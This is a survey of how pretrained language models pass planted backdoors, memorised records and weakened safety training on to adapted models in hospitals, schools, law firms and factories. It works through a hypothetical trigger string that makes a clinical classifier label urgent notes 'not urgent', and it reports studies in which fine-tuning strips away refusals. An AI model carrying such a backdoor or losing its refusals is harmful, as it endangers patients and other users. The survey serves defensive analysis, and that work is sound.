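# Security and privacy weaknesses inherited from pretrained language models in healthcare, education, law and industrial automation

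## How the four sectors reuse pretrained models

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a large body of general text so that others can adapt it to their own tasks. Hospitals, schools, law firms and manufacturers seldom build one themselves. They or their software suppliers take a finished model (the source model), train it a little further or add to it, and use the result (the adapted model) on discharge notes, essays, contracts or maintenance logs. This saves a great deal of money and computing. However, adaptation usually leaves much of the source model in place, so the adapted model can inherit behaviour that someone planted and personal records that the source model memorised.

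Trustworthiness here means security and privacy, although in this field it can also mean other things, such as fairness and accuracy. A model is secure if outsiders cannot alter its behaviour or cause it to make errors they choose, and private if it does not reveal whose data went into it or what those data were. *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) uses the older terms integrity and confidentiality for roughly the same properties.

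### What pretraining produces

Pretraining produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained Google's BERT on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, hid most of those, and adjusted the weights until the network could predict the originals from the surrounding text. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence had really followed another. Neither task required hand-labelled data. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million weights and the larger 340 million.

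BERT is an encoder that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the smaller version, each list has 768 numbers. To get an answer from an embedding, a developer adds a task head, usually a single layer that multiplies the embedding by a grid of weights to produce one score per possible answer. For eleven possible answers, the grid is 11 by 768, or 8,448 weights.

Text-generating large language models (LLMs), such as those in OpenAI's GPT family, predict the next token from the tokens to its left, append the prediction and repeat. BERT can use the tokens on both sides. In the phrases "discharge from the wound" and "discharge from the ward", the word that settles the meaning comes after "discharge". BERT's embedding of "discharge" can therefore differ between the two phrases, while a strictly left-to-right model must produce the same embedding at that position in both.

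LLMs now also serve as encoders. To predict a token, an LLM computes a list of numbers at every position in the text, and a developer can use those lists instead of the text it generates. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) describes the usual method. Developers combine the lists into one, by taking the last or averaging them, and give the model some further training. Often they also change the network so that it can use context on both sides. *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) applied such a method to four LLMs of 1.3 to 8 billion weights and beat encoder-only models by a wide margin on word-level tasks. *LLMs are Also Effective Embedding Models* (Tao, Shen and Gao, 2024) describes a general shift in this direction. A product sold as an "embedding model" may well contain a full LLM, with everything that LLM absorbed in training.

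Researchers still build smaller encoders, though. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) introduced two for medical text, which beat the other biomedical and clinical encoders in its comparison on four of five tasks.

### Four ways to reuse a model

Freezing the encoder is the reuse method that takes the least computation. The organisation runs its own labelled examples through the encoder, collects the embeddings and trains only a head on them. *Towards Accurate and Reliable ICU Outcome Prediction*, a study of intensive-care patients, used BERT and two medical models derived from it to extract embeddings from clinical notes, the first part of this process. All three came from Hugging Face, the best-known public hub for models. One drawback is that the embeddings may suit the new task badly. Devlin and colleagues warn that the embedding BERT produces to summarise a whole input is not a meaningful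 sentence representation without further training.

In full fine-tuning, the organisation adds a head and then updates every weight in both the encoder and the head, using its own labelled data. This takes little compute for BERT. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce each of their results in at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors, starting from the same pretrained file.

Training every weight becomes expensive when a model has billions of them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model*, note that training only some of the parameters becomes more practical as models grow, and list low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as a popular method. LoRA leaves a grid of source weights *W* fixed and trains two thin grids, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. The adapted model then uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and each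 thin grid's shorter side is 8, the organisation trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4%. The trained grids form a small separate file, called an adapter, which the organisation can later remove. People also share adapters, and an organisation that downloads one must trust its supplier as well as the source model's.

An organisation that uses a hosted service doesn't receive the model's weights. It sends text to a provider and gets back embeddings or an answer. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025), a study of chemical experiments, used both hosted and open-weight models. For Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model (anyone can download the weights), it specifies exactly which internal list of numbers served as the embedding. For OpenAI's embedding service, it could only assign the model to the GPT family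 because the architecture is not public.

| Way of reuse | What the adopting organisation can inspect | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, new head | The source weights, the embeddings and its own head | The head |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights, before and after its own training | Every weight |
| LoRA | The source weights and the added weights, separately | The added weights, which it can also remove |
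| Hosted service | The text it sends, the output it gets back, and the provider's documentation | Its instructions and any head of its own; sometimes also fine-tuning on the provider's machines |

In all four cases, the organisation can examine the source model's training data only if the publisher has released them. It can compare the model file with the published original and test how the model behaves, but it can't predict by reading the file's 110 million weights how the model will respond to an input that nobody has tried.

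### What this looks like in each sector

Clinical text suits these models because it is long, unstructured and full of abbreviations. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes regulation, rather than model quality, as the practical bottleneck in clinical use, because clinical systems must be auditable and text-generating models are hard to audit.

*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from ASUS's cloud division that drafts notes for hospital inpatients. It is built on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight LLM with about 8 billion parameters. The developers trained the model with rewards for answers that matched what the care team later did for the patient, then merged the resulting changes back into the original weights to preserve its general abilities. They report that the system has run for more than six months at a public hospital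 and has drafted thousands of notes, using the hospital's own hardware, which can't support a larger model. Clinicians accept or edit each draft before it enters the record.

Physicians who evaluated the model's answers occasionally found stray Chinese characters, which Nagar and colleagues attribute to the Qwen3 base. Nobody planted these characters and they are probably harmless, but the tendency to produce them persisted through medical retraining and affected output meant for clinicians.

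In education, suppose a school has 2,000 short answers that teachers have marked. It can run them through a pretrained encoder and train a head with one output per grade. The teachers' marks determine the 768 weights for each grade. The encoder's millions of weights, which turn a pupil's sentence into numbers, come from its publisher, and the marks don't change them unless the school also fine-tunes the encoder.

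A legal search tool can use a pretrained encoder without adding a task-specific head. The firm computes an embedding for each of its documents and for the lawyer's question, then returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. If the encoder is a hosted service, every document passes through the provider's machines. Legal technology researchers took an early interest in reusable encoders. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) described BERT as needing about four days of pretraining on Google's cloud processors and only simple fine-tuning afterwards.

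Manufacturers have a similar search problem. In *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical factory with five years of maintenance logs in which technicians have recorded the same pump failure in different words. BERT can match descriptions that a keyword search would miss, but they warn that it may be too slow when a machine is failing and seconds count.

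An LLM that drafts code for an industrial controller or issues commands to a robot can do more damage than a bad search result, which wastes an engineer's time. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, make the general point that a failure that would only produce bad text in a chatbot affects the outside world once the same model can operate databases, terminals or robots.

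### From BERT to a hospital classifier

A pretrained model is often reused several times in succession. One well-documented chain of reuse runs from Google to four hospitals in Oxfordshire, England, and a different group controls each step.

Google controls the first link. It chose the books and the Wikipedia text, trained BERT and published the weights.

The second link is *BioBERT* (2019). Its developers started from BERT's weights and continued pretraining for 23 days on eight graphics processors, using abstracts and full articles from PubMed, the biomedical literature database. They published the resulting model, which is on Hugging Face under the dmis-lab account.

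A team from Harvard, MIT and Microsoft Research controls the third. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, trained BioBERT further on about 2 million clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of patient records with identifying details removed. They also released versions that start directly from BERT, but ClinicalBERT here means the one built on BioBERT. The notes all come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Hurtful Words* (2020), which describes a separate clinical model trained on the same database, reports that the database covers 38,597 adults and 7,870 newborns in intensive care there between 2001 and 2012.

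Scores on a test of medical inference rose with each step, from 77.6% for BERT to 80.8% for BioBERT and 82.7% for ClinicalBERT. The procedure took Alsentzer and colleagues roughly 17 to 18 days on a single graphics processor. They said they released the model because some institutions lacked the resources to repeat the work. The copy on Hugging Face is hosted under the first author's personal account.

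Yuan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors*, set out to identify which infection each of 938,150 antibiotic prescriptions in Oxfordshire was meant to treat. Clinicians had typed the reason into a free-text box, with misspellings and abbreviations. Clinical researchers sorted the 4,000 most common entries into eleven categories, and the team fine-tuned ClinicalBERT on them. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.97 on prescriptions from three Oxford hospitals and 0.98 on those from a fourth hospital, in Banbury, which had supplied no training data. (F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and 1 is perfect.) The classifier was part of a research study and was not in clinical use.

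The Oxford team controlled the labels, the 279-second final training run and the machine that ran the classifier. Nearly all the computing and text behind the finished classifier came from people the hospitals had never dealt with.

Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's hosted platform, where it scored 0.95 and 0.97. GPT-4, given instructions but no training examples, scored 0.71 and 0.86. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to what current services can do. The difference in control is still relevant. The team had to review everything it uploaded for personal data, whereas the fine-tuned ClinicalBERT ran locally.

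Other medical researchers have also started from ClinicalBERT. *Using artificial intelligence to develop a measure of orthopaedic treatment success* applied it to orthopaedic notes, and *A pre-trained language model approach for triaging surgical patients* tested it for deciding which patients should visit an anaesthesia clinic before surgery. A fault in ClinicalBERT could therefore reach several unrelated hospitals at once, which is why Jia and colleagues call a weakness in a shared pretrained model a "single point of failure".

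### Who might attack, and how researchers measure it

Four kinds of attacker matter most for inherited weaknesses, and they differ mainly in what they control.

A malicious publisher has the most control, over the training data, the training itself and every file in the download. Someone who tampers in transit controls only the download, which they alter or replace between an honest publisher and the adopting organisation. Public hubs offer several openings for this. A malicious contributor of training data never handles the model, but writes a web page, an article or a record and relies on someone else to train on it. Such attackers can also target the data used for fine-tuning. *SoK* (Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of privacy in healthcare LLMs, includes outsiders who inject fabricated patient records into a hospital's data feeds to distort later fine-tuning. An ordinary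 user can only send inputs to the finished system and look at the outputs.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide attackers more finely, separating, for example, a user who sends a few prompts from one who sends many and adjusts each based on the last response. They also list insiders, whom Tahera and colleagues treat as the most serious concern while a hospital prepares its data. Much of what insiders do there is careless rather than hostile, such as exporting unmasked records for a shift handover or leaving patient identifiers in a debugging log.

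The attacker's knowledge also matters. Researchers, including Yang and colleagues, distinguish white-box access, where the attacker has the weights and training details, from black-box access, where the attacker can only submit queries. This distinction is clear enough for a single model but less clear when a model is built from a pretrained one. An ordinary user of the Oxfordshire classifier would have black-box access to the classifier but could download ClinicalBERT, which contains every weight the classifier started from.

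For attacks that plant hidden behaviour, researchers report two figures side by side. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, the attacker wants *E\**(*x\**) = *y\**, meaning that the compromised model *E\** gives the attacker's chosen answer *y\** on a doctored input *x\**. The attacker often also wants *E\**(*x*) = *y*, the correct answer on an ordinary input, so that nobody notices. Attack success rate measures the first and clean accuracy the second. Suppose a hospital classifier labels any note that contains a certain rare phrase "not urgent":

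- Clean accuracy: the classifier labels 970 of 1,000 ordinary notes correctly, which is 97%.
- Attack success rate: it labels 190 of 200 urgent notes containing the phrase "not urgent", which is 95%.

A hospital that tests only on ordinary notes gets the first figure and would probably accept the model. The second figure depends on which notes the tester counts. All 200 here are urgent, because notes correctly labelled "not urgent" would count as successes even without an attack. The classifier also mislabels some urgent notes without the attack. If it mislabels 6 of the same 200 when the phrase is removed, the attack accounts for about 92 of the 95 percentage points.

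## What adaptation keeps and what it removes

A flaw in a source model harms an adopting organisation only if it survives adaptation. Whether it survives depends on how much of the model the organisation changes and whether the organisation's training data contain anything that would expose the flaw.

### Why a task head can't undo its encoder

The adapted model computes *M*(*x*) = *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *x* is the input text, *f* is the encoder and *g* is the task head. The head receives only the embedding *f*(*x*). If *f* gives two notes the same embedding, *M* gives them the same answer, no matter which head the hospital trains or how many labelled notes it has.

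Two different notes rarely get exactly the same embedding, so the argument needs a version for embeddings that are merely close. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple, *L*, of the change in its input:

|*g*(*u*) − *g*(*v*)| ≤ *L* ‖*u* − *v*‖

Here *u* and *v* are any two embeddings and ‖*u* − *v*‖ is the distance between them. Every linear head has this property. For a head that multiplies the embedding by weights and adds up the results, *L* is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If *L* is 3, two notes whose embeddings are 0.1 apart get scores at most 0.3 apart. A head with very large weights could separate them, but it would also magnify other small differences.

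The argument also applies to LLMs that generate text. The last layer, which scores each possible next token, corresponds to *g*, and everything before it corresponds to *f*.

### A planted string in two dimensions

Suppose an encoder produces embeddings of only two numbers, (*a*, *b*), with routine notes near (1, 0) and urgent ones near (0, 1). The hospital trains a head on its own labelled notes, and the resulting score is 2*a* − 2*b*, where positive means routine. Routine notes score about 2 and urgent notes about −2.

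Now suppose a malicious publisher trained the encoder to map every note containing a certain string to (3, 0). All such notes score 6, so the classifier labels them routine. No head could separate the urgent ones from the rest, because they all have the same embedding. The publisher doesn't need to know the hospital's head. Any head of the form *pa* + *qb* that gives routine notes a positive score must have a positive *p*, so it also gives (3, 0) a positive score of 3*p*.

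The hospital next fine-tunes the whole model, which moves notes with the string to (2.4, 0.3) and lowers their score to 4.2. The model still classifies urgent notes with the string as routine. To change that, fine-tuning would have had to move the planted point more than three times as far in the same direction. Accuracy on ordinary notes doesn't change, because none of them contain the string.

Fine-tuning moves the planted point so little because it adjusts weights to reduce errors on the training notes, and none of those notes contains the string. The point moves at all only because ordinary and planted inputs pass through the same weights. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) derives a similar result for an idealised language model with a fixed encoder and a trainable linear last layer, in which contexts with different underlying structure have embeddings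 at right angles. In this model, the first training update changes the scores for a context in proportion to how far the new data depart from the old predictions there, so the scores stay the same where the data match those predictions.

Ordinary test scores are also poor at revealing attacks on real medical models. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers that discouraged vaccination. The resulting model recommended vaccines for 20.4% of patient notes, compared with 99.5% for a version fine-tuned on clean answers. On a standard medical exam benchmark, the two scored 78.9% and 81.9% respectively. The attack came through the fine-tuning data, not the source model, but a hospital relying on the benchmark would still have missed it.

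The numbers in the two-dimensional example are invented, and real backdoors vary in how well they survive fine-tuning.

### The robustness-transfer theorems

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022; presented at NeurIPS 2023) proves two theorems about how far a linear head can rely on its encoder for robustness. A model is robust in this sense if no input change smaller than a chosen size alters its answer.

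For a classifier, let *s*<sub>y</sub> be the score of the class it currently chooses, *s*<sub>j</sub> the score of some other class, and *w*<sub>y</sub> and *w*<sub>j</sub> the head's weights for each. An altered input *x*′ can't change the answer if, for every other class,

‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ ≤ |*s*<sub>y</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub>| / ‖*w*<sub>y</sub> − *w*<sub>j</sub>‖

In the hospital example, the difference in weights is (2, −2), which has a length of about 2.83. An urgent note has a score gap of 2, so it stays labelled urgent under any alteration that moves its embedding by less than 2 / 2.83, or about 0.71. The planted string moves the embedding by more than that both before fine-tuning (3.16) and after it (2.5).

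The other theorem concerns the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. It limits how much the average loss can rise when an attacker makes the worst small alteration *δ* to every input:

rise in loss ≤ *L*(*W*) · *C*₁ · average of max ‖*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*)‖ + *C*₂ √(ln(2/*ρ*) / 2*n*)

*L*(*W*) measures the size of the head's weights, and *n* is the number of inputs in the average. The final term accounts for the inputs being only a sample, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − *ρ*. The theorem assumes that the head is linear, that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and that the loss is *C*₁-Lipschitz and at most *C*₂. It applies regardless of how the encoder was trained.

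Both theorems hold in only one direction. A stable encoder with a modest head guarantees a robust classifier, but an unstable encoder doesn't prove that the classifier is fragile. In the experiments with a head trained on small photographs, 13.4% of the images met the classifier condition, and all of them withstood attack. The classifier got 42.2% of all images right under attack, including many that didn't meet the condition.

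An encoder's stability can also fail to carry over to unfamiliar data. Nern and colleagues tested an encoder already trained to resist small alterations on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The average worst-case shift in its embeddings was 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on photographs of scenery and 15.7 on low-resolution images. Heads for the scenery and low-resolution tasks had similar ordinary accuracy, 91% and 92%, but scored 85% and 16% under attack. All these experiments used images, where an alteration can be arbitrarily small. The algebra for the classifier condition works for any pair of inputs, including a clinical note with and without an extra phrase, but the measured figures may not carry over to text.

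Ordinary pretraining does not guarantee a robust classifier. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves, for a simplified model, that even when an encoder fits its pretraining data well, the classifier built on it can still be fragile.

### What full fine-tuning changes

The discussion so far has mostly assumed a fixed encoder *f*. Full fine-tuning replaces it with a new encoder *f*′, and anything proved about *f* may be false of *f*′. In Nern and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning reduced one encoder's accuracy under attack from 42.2% when frozen to 3.9%, although its ordinary accuracy rose from 70.9% to 94.2%. With the ImageNet encoder on the same task, full fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 15.8% to 38.4%. Fine-tuning can therefore destroy good inherited properties and repair bad ones, and the adopting organisation can't control which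 happens unless it tests for the property in question.

In practice *f*′ usually stays fairly close to *f*. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020) compared BERT's attention weights before and after fine-tuning and found them far closer than those of two independently initialised models would be. The fine-tuning runs took only 100 to 10,000 updates.

Larger models change more than that might suggest. *TopoTuner* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on school mathematics problems changed 15% to 31% of the weights by more than a millionth in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The average relative change was 13% to 26%, but this is hard to interpret because a weight close to zero can double without much effect. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) looked at the overall structure of the weights instead. A grid of weights is equivalent to a sum of simple patterns, each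 with its own strength. Fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA3-8B mainly strengthened the patterns that were already strongest and left the rest largely unchanged.

How far training moves a model's weights is, on its own, a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how far different training stages moved the weights of published models, as a share of the weights' overall size. Long stretches of pretraining moved them by about 37%, and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) by 15% to 16%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, moved them by about 0.1% or less. Yet each preference-training update changed the models' outputs hundreds to thousands of times more than a random change of the same size would have, compared with about five times for supervised fine-tuning. These stages used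 far more data than a typical hospital has, so the figures are a guide to proportions rather than to the effects of a hospital's own training run.

A backdoor or a memorised record can survive a large change to the weights if the change barely affects the model's output on the inputs that trigger it, and a tiny change in the right direction could remove it. An organisation therefore can't tell whether either remains by measuring how much the weights changed.

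### Frozen encoders, LoRA, merging and quantisation

With a frozen encoder, *f* doesn't change and the argument applies in full. Retraining the head on better labels doesn't fix any of the encoder's faults.

LoRA also leaves the source weights unchanged, but its added weights help compute the embedding, so *f* changes. Even a small adapter can change *f* substantially, as the medical results below show. Removing the adapter later restores the original encoder, including any fault the adapter had been masking.

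Merging combines the weights of several models. If two teams fine-tune the same source weights *W* to obtain *W* + *D*₁ and *W* + *D*₂, averaging the results gives *W* + ½*D*₁ + ½*D*₂. This halves each team's changes but keeps the source weights at full strength. Because sibling models share any fault in *W*, merging them adds no fresh weights to dilute it. Some merging methods also drop part of each change at random and scale up the rest. Shiromani derived a formula for the resulting damage that was accurate to within about a factor of two wherever the technique worked. When half of an update's entries are dropped, the formula predicts damage of around 0.3 of the update's own effect for supervised fine-tuning but under 0.001 for typical preference training.

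Adding a safety adapter can fail to make a model safer, and an error in the merge can make it less safe. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, added a safety adapter at half strength to adapters for medicine, law and finance. The correct merge is *B*<sub>d</sub>*A*<sub>d</sub> + ½*B*<sub>s</sub>*A*<sub>s</sub>, where *d* is domain and *s* is safety. An earlier version of the code combined the *A* matrices and the *B* matrices separately before multiplying them, which cut the safety adapter's contribution to a quarter and added unwanted products such as *B*<sub>d</sub>*A*<sub>s</sub>. It also left out some of the safety adapter's layers. In the two models that had safety training, the faulty merge raised the share of harmful requests the models did not refuse by an average of 9.1 percentage points, and the correct merge raised it by 1.3.

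Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits and rounding it to the nearest available value. A four-bit format has 16 values. The rounding slightly changes nearly every weight without regard to any task, so it will probably leave a planted point as extreme as (3, 0) on the same side of the boundary. It is more likely to move cases that were already close to the boundary across it. This is a guess from geometry and could be wrong for a particular model.

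Limited numerical precision can also leave pretrained weights unchanged during training. If the software keeps its only copy of the weights in a common 16-bit format, rounding erases small updates. Shiromani found that this kept 36% to 99% of the weights in a half-billion-weight model from ever changing, depending on the size of the training steps. An organisation could therefore believe that it had updated every weight when most were still identical to the publisher's.

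### Why safety training wears off

Planted behaviour can survive fine-tuning because the training data don't involve it. The source model's safety training may be less durable. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide the training. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) points out that commercial providers don't repeat this expensive step after a customer fine-tunes a model, implicitly assuming that the model will still refuse harmful requests.

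A hospital's training data contain few harmful requests and no planted strings, yet fine-tuning on them can remove refusals while leaving the response to a planted string intact. One likely reason is that some refusals lie much closer to the decision boundary. In the same two-dimensional head, suppose a positive score now means that the model answers and a negative score means that it refuses. A question about lethal doses, worded like a pharmacist's query, might land at (0.45, 0.55) and score −0.2. A shift of 0.07 in the right direction is enough to turn that refusal into an answer, and medical fine-tuning pushes in that direction because it supplies thousands of similar questions, all with answers. The planted string's embedding had to move more than 2 units to cross the boundary, and nothing in the training data pushed it that way.

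Some evidence supports this. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) trained versions of Llama-2 to refuse using different safety examples, then fine-tuned them on new tasks. Refusals weakened most when the safety examples most resembled the later task, and harmfulness scores differed by up to 10.33%. Paramkusham's safety adapter provides another clue. It was trained on the preferred answers from a well-known collection of human preferences, most of which were helpful answers rather than refusals. Applied on its own to Google's Gemma-2 2B, it raised the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse from 1.5% to 24.5%.

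*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that harmful training examples could undo safety training and that common, harmless datasets also weakened it, though less. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work, which found that harmless examples formatted as lists, bullet points or mathematics tended to weaken safety the most. Fraser and colleagues also found that safety scores were unstable after fine-tuning, which makes any single measurement hard to trust.

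### Medical and legal measurements

The most useful studies test the same model before and after adaptation. Paramkusham fine-tuned small models on 9,502 medical questions or 15,000 legal examples, using LoRA on source weights stored in four bits. He then sent each model 200 harmful requests and counted the replies without a refusal phrase. That count includes useless replies as well as dangerous ones.

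*JMedEthicBench* (2026) used three-turn Japanese medical conversations designed to elicit unsafe answers, and compared two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with medical models fine-tuned from them. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and a medical version of it for biased judgments, using pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details.

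| Source model | Adapted to | What the study measured | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Medicine | Harmful requests not refused | 1.5% | 11.8% | Paramkusham |
| Gemma-2 2B | Law | Harmful requests not refused | 1.5% | 2.2% | Paramkusham |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Medicine | Harmful requests not refused | 8.5% | 13.3% | Paramkusham |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Law | Harmful requests not refused | 8.5% | 10.2% | Paramkusham |
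| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | Safety score (higher is safer) | 5.60 | 4.50 | *JMedEthicBench* |
| Qwen3-32B | Medicine | Safety score (higher is safer) | 6.40 | 4.85 | *JMedEthicBench* |
| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | Biased judgments in 40 pairs | 6 | 13 | *Stress-testing medical large language models* |

The results in every row get worse after adaptation, but by very different amounts. The two legal changes are small enough to be noise, and the difference in biased judgments could be chance because it is based on only 40 pairs. A third small model, TinyLlama, refused none of the 200 requests before adaptation, so it had no safety training for adaptation to remove.

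An earlier version of Paramkusham's study reported that Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned for law, failed to refuse 70% of harmful requests. The model often wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, but the scoring program recognised only straight ones and so missed many refusals. Correcting this cut the figure to 10.2%.

Comparisons between different published models produce more alarming numbers, but these are harder to interpret. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested models on 1,100 risky medical questions about subjects such as overdoses and covert poisoning. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. The figure was 61.2% for UltraMedical, a medical model from the same Llama family, and 4.8% for another medical fine-tune. The UltraMedical comparison shows the effect of fine-tuning only if that model started from the Instruct version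 rather than the plain pretrained one, which has had no safety training. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found UltraMedical consistently safer than its counterpart, while three other medical model families became less safe. Both results may be right because the studies set different tasks, but a buyer can't infer much about a model's safety from the word "medical" in its name.

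Adapting a model can make it less safe without making it much less capable. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, a model that takes spoken input, on harmless questions and answers. Its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by 53 percentage points, while its accuracy on a reasoning test fell by about 5. Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly warn, in guidance described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its task performance intact.

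General safety tests may also miss failures specific to a model's field. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined published medical and law models derived from Llama-2. Neither model complied with any of 100 general harmful requests stated plainly, but the medical model complied with 29% of harmful requests from its own field, and the law model with 17%. They don't report field-specific results for the original Llama-2, so some of these failures may predate the fine-tuning.

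They also examined the medical model's internal activations. In a safety-trained LLM, harmful and harmless requests produce different activations, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives a "refusal direction". Shifting the activations along this direction makes the model more likely to refuse. After medical fine-tuning, the two groups were closer together and the signal along this direction was about a quarter weaker. Almost all of the weakening came from small changes in earlier layers, which altered the input to the layer they examined.

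However, the source model's refusal direction still worked in the medical model. Strengthening it cut the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%, whereas strengthening the medical model's own refusal direction cut it only to 25%. Fine-tuning had apparently weakened the refusal mechanism without erasing it. This is useful to an organisation adopting the model, but a harmful mechanism could also persist when it seems to have gone.

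### When a pretrained encoder helps

Inheriting a model can also make a classifier safer. In *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with and without CLIP, an OpenAI encoder pretrained on 400 million images with captions. They applied defences with mathematical guarantees, which usually reduce accuracy a lot, especially when labelled data are scarce. The study had only 5,000 labelled images in ten classes.

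One defence, bagging, trains many classifiers on small random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. A few poisoned examples can then affect only a few of the classifiers. Each classifier has very little data to learn from, but with a good encoder a small sample is enough because only a head has to be trained. A good encoder also helps with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide any one person's contribution. That noise does much less harm when training a small head on good embeddings than when training a whole network.

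| Measure | Linear classifier from scratch | Deep network from scratch | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with bagging | 35.2% | 55.9% | 97.9% |
| Poisoned training examples tolerated, on average | 1.3 | 2.8 | 68.8 |
| Size of image alteration tolerated, on average | 0.295 | 0.625 | 1.482 |
| Accuracy with differential privacy | 23.7% | 14.2% | 95.6% |

The CLIP figures come from a frozen encoder, except those for tolerated image alterations, where fine-tuning the encoder worked better. With a frozen encoder, an organisation can also honour a request to delete someone's data by retraining just the head, without that person's records, which takes orders of magnitude less time than retraining a deep network.

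These gains are large, and small hospitals or schools with few labelled examples would benefit most. The results come from one image encoder, so the size of the benefit for text is uncertain. More importantly, Liu and colleagues assumed that the encoder was sound and that its pretraining data were public and not sensitive, and they declared the encoder's own security and privacy out of scope. In their catalogue of weaknesses in pretrained models, Jia and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this study, examined what happens when those assumptions fail.

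The hospital example shows why the assumption matters. Suppose the hospital trains 1,000 heads on different samples of its notes and lets them vote. The vote protects it against a few mislabelled notes, but every head receives (3, 0) for a note with the planted string, so nearly all of them will vote "routine". Similarly, applying differential privacy while training the head protects the patients in the hospital's own training data, but not people whose records the source model had already memorised.

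## Tampered files and impostor models

A tampered download can contain malicious code that runs when someone opens or launches the files, before the model produces any output. A backdoor in the weights, like the planted string in the hospital example, has no effect until someone uses the model. The malicious code has the same access as the person who ran it, which on a hospital data scientist's computer could include patient records and the passwords to other systems. With a hosted service, the provider bears the risk of running such code instead.

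### What a model repository contains

Downloading a model usually means copying a folder of files, called a repository. The weights take up most of the space, but software needs some of the other files to run them.

| Part | What it does | What an attacker who alters it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the numbers learned in training | Change the model's behaviour and, in some file formats, run code on loading |
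| Configuration | Gives settings such as the number of layers, and sometimes which code to use | Direct the loading software to malicious code |
| Loader code | Builds models that the standard software doesn't support | Run any program |
| Tokenizer | Converts text to numbered tokens and back | Make the model receive different words from those the user typed |
| Chat template | Arranges a conversation and any standing instructions into the text the model reads | Add instructions that the user never sees |

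Many repositories have no loader code, and encoders such as BERT have no chat template because they don't hold conversations.

Some file formats store everything needed to restore a model, while others store only its weights. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to compare the main machine-learning frameworks. A file that contains only weights is safer to open, but if the model's design isn't in a library the organisation has already installed, the software must get it elsewhere, often from code in the same repository.

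### Why loading a file can run code

PyTorch, one of the most popular frameworks, saves weights in pickle, a format built into Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding something in the computer's memory, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. A harmless file might create a 4,096-by-4,096 grid and fill it with stored numbers. But pickle instructions can also call other functions, including ones that start programs. Loading a pickle file without restrictions therefore means running code written by whoever made the file.

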